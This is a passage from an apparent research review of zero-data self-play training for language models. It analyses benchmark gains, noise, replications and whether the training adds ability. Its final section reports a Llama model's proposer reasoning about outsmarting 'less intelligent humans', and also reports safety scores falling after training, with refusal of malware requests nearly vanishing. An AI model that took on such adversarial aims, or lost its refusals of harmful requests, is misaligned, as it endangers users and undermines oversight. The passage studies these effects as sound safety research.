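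The trend comes entirely from mathematics, since the coding gains do not increase with size. The 14B model's mathematics gain is also partly due to a low starting score of 20.2, below the 7B model's 23.9 and only slightly above the 3B model's 18.8. A larger model from the same family would normally be better at mathematics, so this score may understate the 14B model's ability. If it had started level with the 7B model in mathematics and its final score had been unchanged, its overall gain would have been about 11.4 points, still the largest of the three but only slightly above the 7B model's 10.2. After training, the 14B model leads the 7B model by 2.9 points overall, while the 7B model leads the 3B model by 9.7.

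For Llama, SimpleRL-Zoo's method reached 20.5, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for Absolute Zero. Most of its advantage was in coding, even though its training questions were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Absolute Zero gains less on weaker models. Llama's result fits that, but initial scores generally predict gains poorly, because the 7B and 14B coder models started with nearly equal scores and gained different amounts.

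### R-Zero on four base models

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on two Qwen3 models and on two OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with additional pretraining. The mathematics average covers seven tests, and the general average below covers SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBEH. All final scores come from the third iteration.

| Base model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Gain | General before | General after | Gain |
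|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 49.07 | 6.49 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 54.69 | 5.51 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 3.8 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 29.32 | 2.68 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 38.52 | 2.11 | 11.7 | 23.0 | 11.3 |

The abstract of *R-Zero* reports the 4B model's gain on general tests as 7.54 points, but that figure is the increase in an overall average of four parts, one of which is mathematics. The gain on the three general tests alone is 7.9 points.

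All four models improved on both averages, so the effect is not limited to one family. Unlike in Absolute Zero, the gains did not grow with model size. In both families, the smaller model gained slightly more in mathematics. Qwen3-8B started higher and had less room to improve, but this does not explain the small gains of the OctoThinker models, which started lower.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether R-Zero helps when labelled questions are available. They trained the 4B base model by GRPO on about 12,000 labelled mathematics questions, both directly and after R-Zero. The version trained with R-Zero first scored 2.35 points higher, and they conclude that self-play reached a level that labelled training alone could not. The comparison does not establish this, because that version received more training in total. A better test would give the directly trained model the same extra computation,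 using either the same labelled questions or a larger set.

### How few questions can decide a comparison

The AIME has 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score. Absolute Zero's coder model went from 3.3 to 10.0 on the 2025 AIME by solving three problems instead of one. The AMC test has 40 questions, worth 2.5 points each.

A standard error estimates how much a score might change if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. It is about 7 points for a model that solves 20% of an AIME paper and about 2 points for one that solves 73% of the 500 questions in MATH-500. The coder model's mathematics average across the six tests has a standard error of about 2 points, with most of that uncertainty coming from the AIME and AMC.

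The gain of 15.2 points is far larger than this, and it doesn't depend on the small tests. The coder model improved by 18.6 points on MATH-500, 19.1 on Minerva and 16.3 on OlympiadBench, which together have more than 1,400 questions. But the overall lead of 1.8 points over Open-Reasoner-Zero is about one standard error if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so a different choice of questions could easily reverse it.

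*R-Zero* averages scores over 32 sampled answers to each AIME and AMC question. This removes much of the luck in a single answer, but the tests are still short. Between the first and second iterations, the 4B model's score fell from 9.17 to 4.27 on the 2025 AIME and rose from 10.52 to 15.10 on the 2024 AIME. Because these are two editions of the same competition, the opposite changes are more likely to be noise than a real change in ability.

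*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a solver on tasks from a frozen model, so no proposer needs training. The full method refines the tasks in steps, while a simpler version samples them independently. With an 8B model, the full method averaged 53.60 over seven mathematics tests and the simpler version averaged 51.78. This lead comes from four more correct answers on the two AIME tests, where the full method solved 11 of 60 questions and the simpler version solved 7. On the other five tests, the simpler version averaged slightly higher, 67.8 to 67.7.

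Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. The main tables for Absolute Zero and R-Zero give one score per trained model, without a range from repeated runs. Two runs with the same settings can give different results because the model samples different tasks and answers, and in self-play an early difference also affects which tasks come later. A standard error based on the number of questions does not include this variation.

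Choosing the best checkpoint can also inflate a result. *Questioning the Questions* reports, for each subject area, the round with the highest benchmark average. If five rounds are equally good and chance moves each measured average by about 1 point, the highest of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Comparisons between methods remain reasonable if the best round is chosen for each, but their gains over the untrained model are overstated.

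### When the untrained model scores too low

A model that can solve a problem may still score zero if it does not give its answer in the expected form. Base models are especially likely to do this because they are trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. Training that rewards final answers in the expected form can therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero as a baseline for R-Few. Some of them also worked on the original, so the new run is not fully independent. The table shows the 4B model's scores on the eight tests that both papers report, before and after training.

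| Test | Original paper | Gain | Later run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.7 → 57.3 | 11.6 | 47.5 → 48.2 | 0.7 |
| Minerva | 38.2 → 52.9 | 14.7 | 42.3 → 51.2 | 8.9 |
| MATH-500 | 68.2 → 79.6 | 11.4 | 68.2 → 74.8 | 6.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 → 92.1 | 4.3 | 72.6 → 90.6 | 18.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 → 44.6 | 3.6 | 34.8 → 40.6 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.4 → 51.5 | 14.1 | 51.6 → 54.2 | 2.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 20.9 → 27.6 | 6.7 | 25.4 → 27.8 | 2.4 |
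| BBEH | 7.6 → 10.4 | 2.8 | 8.1 → 10.4 | 2.3 |

The two papers' scores differ most for the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, the later paper reports 51.6 for it, about as high as the original paper's score after training. On GSM8K, the later paper's score for the untrained model is lower than the original paper's. After training, the two papers' scores are much closer on both tests. This could be because training mainly fixed problems with the answer format, but differences in prompts or scoring code could also explain it, and the papers do not give the cause.

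On the three general tests, the 4B model gained 7.9 points in the original paper but only 2.4 in the later one. The 8B model gained 3.8 and 1.9 points, respectively. R-Zero's claim that practice in mathematics carries over to other subjects therefore has much weaker support when the starting score is higher. Over all eight tests, the 4B model's average gain was 8.7 points in the original paper and 5.9 in the later one. AMC accounts for about half of that difference even though its starting scores were similar in the two papers, so higher starting scores don't fully explain the lower gain.

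The OctoThinker results also suggest a problem with answer format. The 3B model scored 10.9 on MMLU-Pro before training, about what it would get by guessing among ten options. The 8B model started at 20.2 and rose to 41.5 after training on questions from an untrained Challenger. Using R-Zero's trained Challenger brought no further gain, with a score of 40.9 after three iterations. Brief training on fairly ordinary mathematics questions is unlikely to have doubled the model's knowledge of law, biology and history.

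*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) gives a more direct estimate. Before self-play, its proposer and solver are briefly trained to write out their reasoning and put the final answer in the right form. This training alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 35.27 to 41.54 across six mathematics tests. The 6.3-point gain is almost as large as R-Zero's whole mathematics gain on the same model, although the tests differ. Learning to reason at length before answering may have contributed to the gain, along with learning the format. The paper uses the model after this training as a second baseline, which gives a fairer measure of what self-play adds.

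*Questioning the Questions* reports something similar. Its 4B model scored 47.07 in mathematics after an initial training stage designed around the validity of questions, before any self-play. The untrained model scored 42.58 in the original R-Zero paper. The newer paper gives R-Zero a score of 49.10, almost the same as the original 49.07, but this is only 2.0 points higher than its own model scored after the initial stage.

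Better formatting is unlikely to explain all the gains. In the self-questioning experiments, a majority-vote reward did significantly better than one that checked only the format. Absolute Zero's coder model also gained 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 19.9 before training, and good formatting alone can't make a program pass the tests. Comparing the trained model with a base model trained only on the answer format would give a fair estimate of the gain in reasoning.

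### Replications and re-runs

Many later papers report R-Zero as a baseline, but not all of them retrained it. The three-iteration averages in *R-Diverse*, 49.07 and 54.69, match the original results to two decimal places, and *Agent0* gives the same numbers after rounding. These figures were almost certainly copied, so agreement among these papers does not count as replication.

New runs usually show some improvement, though the amount varies. Yu and colleagues obtained gains of 6.3 points at 4B and 3.8 at 8B over nine tests. Liu and colleagues, who developed SPICE, obtained gains of 3.7 and 3.3 points over 11 tests. Dineen and colleagues ran a variant that did not use majority answers as labels, and it gained only 0.5 points at 8B.

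Liu and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the newer Qwen3 models. Yu and colleagues list those scores beside their own, so readers can compare them with the original results on the four mathematics tests used in both sets of experiments.

| Average of AMC, Minerva, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench | Before | After Absolute Zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, original paper | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.9 |
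| Qwen3-4B, later run | 48.2 | 52.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, later run | 56.4 | 60.0 | 3.6 |

The untrained Qwen3-8B scores higher than the Qwen2.5 coder did after Absolute Zero. The method still improves the newer models, but by at most about a quarter as much, possibly because their pretraining already included much of what Absolute Zero brought out in the older model. The scoring methods also differ, and the later group may not have found settings that suit Qwen3 equally well. In either case, the large gains on Qwen2.5 don't reliably predict how much a newer model will gain.

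It is unclear from these runs which of the two founding systems, Absolute Zero or R-Zero, works better. Liu and colleagues found Absolute Zero ahead on both Qwen3 models, by 1.2 points at 4B and 0.2 at 8B. Yu and colleagues compared their own R-Zero run with the other group's Absolute Zero scores, and R-Zero was ahead by 1.3 points at 4B and 0.9 at 8B.

In their five-day reproduction, Wingard and two teammates measured accuracy only on their own narrow family of number problems, so their results do not test the published scores.

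In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) test EasyRL, a related semi-supervised method in which a model learns repeatedly from answers it has labelled itself. By the third iteration, a 1.5B mathematics model had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and a 7B one from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought little gain or made the models worse, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the labels. The results show the same early peak as R-Zero's 4B model, although the study is not a replication of Absolute Zero or R-Zero, and here the larger model gained more.

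The same study tested how well language models judge open-ended responses, since measured gains on such tasks often depend on a model's judgment. It used 150 examples designed to mislead a judge through length, formatting or a confident tone. Without written criteria, the nine judges chose the better response between 36% and 54% of the time on average, and most did no better than chance. With criteria, they chose correctly 64% to 84% of the time. Ordinary comparisons should be easier than these, but a gain of a few points on a test like AlpacaEval, which *G-Zero* uses, could still partly reflect a style that the judge prefers.

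### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in the Absolute Zero experiments has 14B parameters, and the largest in R-Zero's has 8B. Self-play SWE-RL improved a 32B model, which is evidence that self-play can work at a larger size. But the method depends on human-written software, so this result provides little evidence about training without outside material.

Zhao and colleagues leave the question of how gains change with scale to future work. Their three coder models are too few to predict results at ten or a hundred times the size, especially since the gains on Qwen3 were much smaller. The original experiments also used modest compute. Wingard puts the 7B run at about 60 hours on four A800 processors, or 240 processor-hours.

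Researchers at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle contributed to both R-Zero and R-Few, but their experiments used open base models with at most 8B parameters. These experiments cannot show whether any company uses zero-data training for its leading models, or whether the method would improve a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning on human-written questions.

Yu, Mou and colleagues tested much larger models as question writers, without training them. They asked each model for 1,000 questions or instructions and measured the variety of the output with the Vendi score. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A set of 175 seed instructions, collected for an earlier project, scored 20.0. When the prompts drew on that whole set, the generated questions scored 29.1. Evidently, asking a more capable model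 for tasks is not enough to get a wide range of them, though a proposer trained to vary its questions might do better.

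## Whether the training adds ability or draws out what was already there

A higher benchmark score can mean that a model has become more likely to give answers it could already produce, or that it has learned to do something new. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly selects among answers the base model already has, a view often called elicitation. Others think enough practice builds skills the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both views in the debate over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The same question applies to zero-data training, where the solver learns in much the same way.

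The elicitation view starts from the fact that the training algorithms can only reinforce answers the model has written. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that one family of these algorithms makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Supporters of the practice view can accept this, because they argue that skills learned on problems the model can sometimes solve may combine to let it solve others.

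If the elicitation view is right, pretraining limits what zero-data training can achieve. A user could also get some of the benefit without training by sampling the base model many times and checking the answers.

### What pass@k can decide

Pass@k scores are the main evidence in this debate. In the made-up test below, 40 of the 100 problems are moderately hard, 40 are very hard, and neither model can solve the other 20.

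| | Chance on each moderate problem | Chance on each very hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 20.8% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0.1% | 38.0% | 49.0% | 80.0% |

Training nearly doubles pass@1 because the model becomes reliable on the moderate problems. Pass@256 falls by about 31 points because the trained model solves a very hard problem only once in 1,000 tries on average, compared with once in 50 before. With 10,000 tries the trained and original models do equally well, so the drop at 256 tries doesn't show that training removed the ability to solve many of these problems. Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem within k tries, which is not quite the same as whether it can solve the problem at all.

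The same limit applies when pass@k rises. If a base model has a one-in-100,000 chance of solving a problem, all 1,024 tries will fail about 99% of the time. Training that raised the chance to 50% would appear to have created a new ability, and for most purposes it would have. Because a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, it is more useful to ask how rare the correct solutions were before training than whether the model "could already" produce them.

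Lucky guesses are another complication. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 tries. Programs that must pass several tests are much harder to get right by luck.

### Evidence from training on human-written questions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that the training draws out ability the model already had. Several of them, including Andrew Zhao, also worked on Absolute Zero. The group compared base and instruction-tuned models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models caught up with and overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva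 mathematics test, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. In a separate run, the score on the training questions with one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the score with 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems.

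A trained model's answers vary less, which could explain its poor results over many tries. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore the variety, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. They also found that, across six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if training only draws out existing ability, it has yet to make much of that ability reliable.

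In a smaller experiment, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each problem. GSM8K is fairly easy, so this is weak evidence about hard problems. The researchers also concluded that short training mainly teaches a format that helps the model use what it knows, while longer training can modestly improve its reasoning.

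In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separated the gains of 20 released models into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer within the length limit, and reliability is the gain from finished answers being correct more often. Reach is the gain on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the equivalent gain for the base model. On physics problems, at the length limits used in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

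When a trained model finishes more of its answers within a token limit, it can easily look as if it has gained new ability. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 0.68 and their base models 0.44 when answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 0.80, so they could already solve many of these problems but needed more tokens to do it.

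Yang's definition of a new problem can count problems that the base model sometimes solves, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight tries about 85% of the time. When Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up as new. All 20 models started from versions that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and none trained on questions it had written itself, so the results apply only indirectly to Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

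### The same test on Absolute Zero

Chae and colleagues tested Absolute Zero directly by comparing their two trained models, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with the base models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME problems. As in the RLVR results, the trained models did better than the base models with a few tries but worse with many.

The base models' lead at high k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play preserves the range of problems a model can solve better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the proposer keeps supplying varied tasks. They may be right, but their pass@k curves do not include an RLVR model trained from the same starting point, and the tests may also have been too small to detect a real loss. The results do not show that Absolute Zero expanded the range of problems these two models could solve.

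Chae and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the training could not have added ability. Each update only changes the probabilities of answers the model can already sample, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever tasks the proposer writes. This is correct, but real models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero.

A second version of the argument covers answers that are merely very unlikely. Chae and colleagues argue that one update can multiply the total probability of these answers by no more than a fixed constant, and conclude that the probability remains negligible. This does not follow for a long run. If the constant were 1.05, the limit would still allow the probability to grow almost 40 billion times over 500 updates. Such growth may never happen, but the proof does not rule it out.

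They also measured entropy, which is higher when a model's word choices are more varied. Entropy fell during training, as it does in RLVR, though more slowly in a 3B run that left the proposer role untrained. The elicitation view predicts this fall, since the model settles on a few of its existing answers. But a model that had learned a reliable new method would probably become less varied too.

Another measurement, update sparsity, is the share of parameters that training leaves unchanged. It was about 45.7% for the 7B model, lower than for RLVR models from the same base and higher than for models trained on demonstrations. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play is partly exploratory, which would place it between the two. The number of changed parameters is weak evidence for this because it does not show how much each one changed or what effect the change had. The comparison models were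 also public releases, each with its own data and training settings.

The tasks themselves give some support to the practice view. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and found that later ones were harder. The trained 7B model wrote longer answers to harder questions, while the base model adjusted its length much less. This adjustment is useful, but it may be a better use of existing skill rather than a new one. When the researchers controlled difficulty more closely, by replacing the proposer's reward with one that favoured a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

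### New procedures from longer training

Researchers usually can't know whether a base model lacked a skill, because nobody can check all of its pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

The language has rules for replacing one symbol with several, and each rule also works in reverse. For example, if b can become dff, dff can become b. In pretraining, the model saw only single replacements, arranged in chains. During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce long strings to a single symbol and was rewarded only for reaching the correct one. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time.

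During training, the model discovered valid shortcuts. For example, one pair of rules contracts ae to c and bc to a, so bae becomes bc and then a, but the model learned to go directly from bae to a. It also learned to make two unrelated replacements in one step. On 80 held-out problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% within 1,024 tries and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 tries.

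How the model learned from failures seems to have mattered. A comparison model, which trained only on its own successful answers, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It copied everything in a successful answer, including invalid shortcuts that happened not to spoil the result. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps more common in the failures.

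Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 tries, the trained model found valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It could also use its shortcuts with different variables and on a type of circuit that never required them in training.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a model would almost never have produced before. But these procedures combined steps the model already knew, and they appeared only when pretraining had organised those steps in a suitable way. The 256-token limit also makes the gain look larger. Some of the gain resembles what Yang calls finishing, because a base model with more tokens might have reached the answer by the slow route. The limit doesn't explain all of the gain, though. Even on the easiest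 problems, where the slow route fit within the limit, the pretrained model solved only 62.5% in 1,024 tries.

The shortcuts started to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single replacements at around 12,500. Absolute Zero's published settings specify 500 steps. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a short run could end before shortcuts like these have formed.

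Evidence from longer training on ordinary reasoning problems is mixed. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems the base model fails to solve even when sampled many times. Yang's 20 models include a later version, ProRL v2. On physics problems, under the length limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing more of its answers. Physics was not the main subject of that training, so this result does not refute the original claim.

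Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used outside help to expand what models could solve. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model needed many tries to solve or failed to solve in 256 tries. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the model learned from the solutions before continuing with GRPO. Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

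A zero-data system has no teacher, so it has to reach such problems gradually. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens existing skills on problems the model already solves and may produce new skills near the edge of its ability. In self-play, the proposer is rewarded for finding that edge, but the two founding systems look for it among tasks of fairly moderate difficulty. Absolute Zero's proposer receives the most reward for tasks the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and usually receives none for a task with a 1% success rate. The hardest problems in Cai and colleagues' experiment were well beyond this range, so self-play could reach them only if success on easier tasks kept extending the solver's ability.

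### Wrong rewards and remembered problems

Most zero-data experiments use Qwen models, so any peculiarity in how those models were pretrained could affect much of the evidence. One concern is that scores may rise even when the rewards contain no useful information about correctness. Yang cites several works, including *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), in which training with such rewards reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning. If random or wrong rewards can do this, a higher score does not prove that the model learned from its correct answers.

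Some zero-data results raise the same doubt. Dineen and colleagues' 8B model improved despite mostly wrong labels, and so did R-Zero's 4B model in its third iteration. Training on wrong labels may still have taught these models to write out their reasoning or to put the answer where a program could find it.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In the self-questioning experiments, a majority-vote reward did better than a reward for format alone. A stronger test would train the same solver on the same self-written tasks with random rewards and compare its gain with the full system's.

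Contamination is a separate concern. If benchmark problems and solutions appeared in the pretraining data, training could raise a score by making the model better at recalling them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* cites *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper on contaminated data, in warning that a self-play system's gains may come from memory. Leaving benchmark questions out of the zero-data stage does not rule this out, because the base model may have seen them earlier.

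The concern applies most to tests built from older public problems, such as MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC. The 2025 AIME is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, but Absolute Zero's 7B coder model improved on it by only two questions. Freshly generated problems are a better test. Gated self-play may have raised accuracy slightly in the language that Pu and colleagues invented, and *The Frontier Must Grow* reported a larger gain on a fresh exam. Memory of published benchmarks therefore cannot explain every improvement, but it is unknown how much of the gain on standard mathematics tests it does explain.

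Results from other model families help only a little in answering this question. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both improved Llama-based models, but generally less than they improved Qwen models. Qwen's gains may include more remembered material, or the Llama models may have had fewer useful skills for self-play to build on. Yue and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B trained with ordinary RLVR lost its lead over the base model at high k, so that pattern is not unique to Qwen. Chae and colleagues' pass@k results for Absolute Zero cover only Qwen models.

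### What a model can learn from its own output

Another argument for a limit comes from information theory. A model that only reprocesses its own output receives no new facts about the world. If it has not learned the year a treaty was signed, writing more questions about the treaty will not supply the date, though its answers may become more consistent.

A model can still learn to use what it knows. Suppose it can multiply reliably but is poor at finding factors. It can choose 83 and 97, calculate their product, 8,051, and then practise recovering the two numbers from it. The rules of multiplication already determine the answer, so the exercise adds no facts. It may still teach the model a better way to find factors, because working backwards from a product takes more computation than multiplying. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks have the same structure, and so do the puzzles in Abdulsalam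 and colleagues' artificial language, which start from a symbol and expand it.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* uses a measure called epiplexity to separate useful structure from noise. It starts with the shortest description of a dataset that a learner with limited computing power could find:

total length = length of the model + average of log(1 / probability the model gives the data)

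The length of the model is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the learner can extract and reuse. The other term measures what still looks random to it. A list of identical sums has little of either, while a list of random digits is mostly noise. The best practice material falls between these extremes. What counts as structure also depends on the learner, since a set of problems may be only noise to a weak model when a stronger one could learn a method from it.

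How much better a model is at checking answers than producing them matters for a similar reason. When it is better at checking, as in He and colleagues' number puzzle, it can reward its own good answers and improve. The benefit shrinks as its answers approach the quality of its checks, unless the checks also improve. On many tasks, models are little better at checking than at solving. For example, a model that cannot remember a date usually cannot recognise it either. Chen and colleagues note the influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

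R-Zero's majority vote uses a different gap, the one between a single answer and the most common of several. That gap closes once the samples agree, even if their shared answer is wrong.

A Python interpreter can give the model new information. For example, round(2.5) returns 2 in current versions of Python, because the language rounds halves to the nearest even number. A model that predicted 3 could not work out this convention from arithmetic alone. For most programs, the output follows from rules covered in the model's training data. The model may still be unable to apply those rules accurately over many steps, in which case the interpreter provides computation more than new information.

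The solver receives little information through its rewards. Absolute Zero's published settings give it 96,000 rewards over a full run, each with one of three values, so together they can carry at most about 19 kilobytes. The proposer's rewards, the validity checks and the outputs shown in later prompts add more, but rewards alone could not supply a large body of knowledge. They could still do a lot to change which existing methods the model uses, or to help it combine them.

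The epiplexity study ran Absolute Zero on a 3B model for nine iterations to see whether self-play keeps generating useful material. The solver's reward rose overall on all three types of task, but epiplexity did not grow steadily. The study concludes that a rising reward does not show that the system is still producing anything worth learning.

For abduction, the rewards they report support this more clearly than the epiplexity measurements do. The solver's average reward on abduction tasks rose from 0.147 to 0.941, close to its maximum of 1, while the proposer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458. The solver had apparently mastered most of the tasks, and the proposer had not found suitable replacements. The researchers write that rewards rose across all three task types, but the proposer's reward for abduction did not.

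The epiplexity values are less convincing. For induction, they jump between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits from one iteration to the next, with nothing in between. The tasks are unlikely to have changed that abruptly and then changed back. The method takes its estimate from whichever training pass gives the shortest total description, so a small difference could switch it to another pass and greatly change the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that not all the structure it measures helps with a task.

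### How far the AlphaZero comparison goes

AlphaZero, which Yu and colleagues name as an inspiration for self-play in language models, is a clear counterexample to the claim that a closed system cannot gain ability. The rules of Go already determine the value of every position, but working out good moves from them takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaZero gained its skill by doing this computation through self-play. A learner can therefore improve without new facts when the rules contain everything it needs.

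Tracing programs and proving theorems from fixed axioms are similar in this respect. For such tasks, the information argument does not rule out zero-data training taking a model well beyond what the base model can do. But answers to questions about history, medicine or how real people use software depend on facts that the rules of Python do not contain.

Even where the rules are enough, exploration is much harder in language than in Go. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, so a beginner that plays at random will try every kind of move. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, and a solution may take hundreds of steps. Random choices would almost never produce a valid proof. The model has to rely on patterns it learned in pretraining to find anything worth rewarding, and those patterns also make some approaches very unlikely. Yue and colleagues suggest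 that poor exploration of this vast space may explain why RLVR did not expand what their models could solve.

AlphaZero also looked ahead through possible moves before choosing one, and it trained its network to match the results of that search. The search found better moves than the network did alone, so the network had better examples to learn from. Absolute Zero and R-Zero sample separate answers and reward the good ones, but they have no comparable search to improve each answer before the model learns from it.

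AlphaZero's results are also stronger evidence of new ability because it had never seen any human games to recall. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human reasoning, so each gain might come from material it had absorbed before the zero-data training. A zero-data system would need to keep improving on newly created problems, and solve some that its base model could not solve in a very large number of tries, to make as strong a case as AlphaZero's.

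The search agents in *Dr. Zero* also levelled off early, even though they could look up information, so missing information is not the only obstacle to continued improvement. The proposer also has to turn the available information into tasks the solver can still learn from.

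## Safety and oversight when no person chooses the tasks

Absolute Zero rewards a model for answering correctly, using the required format and setting suitably hard tasks. The reward doesn't cover other behaviour, such as whether the model still refuses to help with a crime. Ordinary RLVR has the same gap, but there a person has at least chosen the questions. To look for harmful side effects of self-set training, researchers have read what the models write during training and compared their responses to dangerous requests before and after it.

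### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Absolute Zero run on Llama-3.1-8B, the model was acting as proposer. In its reasoning before designing a program, it wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would puzzle other machine learning models. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment".

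Much of the wording follows from the setting. The researchers prompt the model to write a program that demands deep reasoning, and tell it that a "test subject" will have to work out the answer as an "I.Q. test". The reward is then higher for programs that the solver usually gets wrong. Talk of outsmarting clever machines and less clever people is close to those instructions, though its tone is strange. Llama-3.1-8B was also a base model, so it had no training in how an assistant should express itself. The output mentions a machine learning model called "Snippi", a name that does not appear in the printed instructions.

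Zhao and colleagues write that the Llama model "occasionally" produced such reasoning and that they saw "several instances", but they give no count and print only one example. At the published batch size, the proposer would have written about 25,000 responses by step 132, so several instances could be a very low rate, unless they read only a small share of the responses. They report no instances from the Qwen models.

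The example shows that training does not filter out such reasoning, because the validity checks examine only the proposed program. It does not show that the model had a lasting aim or would have acted on one, or that self-play produced the remark. The untrained Llama might write something similar in response to the same prompt. Other researchers could help settle this by sampling the untrained model a few thousand times, since Zhao and colleagues released their code, models and logs.

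Yu, Mou and colleagues quote the same text in their study of self-play under data scarcity and warn that such reasoning may grow over repeated rounds. This could happen because training reinforces a response's reasoning along with its answer. But training would steadily encourage such remarks only if they tended to accompany better-rewarded programs, which the researchers do not measure.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage a self-improving system safely. They say the method still needs oversight, even though it needs fewer people to prepare tasks.

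### Refusals before and after training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared four of the released Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The four were the 7B and 14B versions of the general base and coder models. The group did not test the Llama model, which produced the "uh-oh moment", so its results are not direct evidence about that model.

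Three of the tests consist of harmful requests: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,000 in SALAD-Bench. In HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, the score is the percentage of responses that a judging model rated safe. In HEx-PHI, it is the percentage that did not get the worst of five ratings. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious software, and its score is the percentage that the tested model clearly refused.

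| Test | 7B base | 14B base | 7B coder | 14B coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 64.0 → 59.5 | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.5 → 63.5 | 66.5 → 60.8 |
| HEx-PHI | 59.0 → 56.3 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 55.3 → 45.0 |
| SALAD-Bench | 75.4 → 69.2 | 78.2 → 70.8 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 73.4 → 67.7 |
| RedCode-Gen | – | – | 31.3 → 0.6 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

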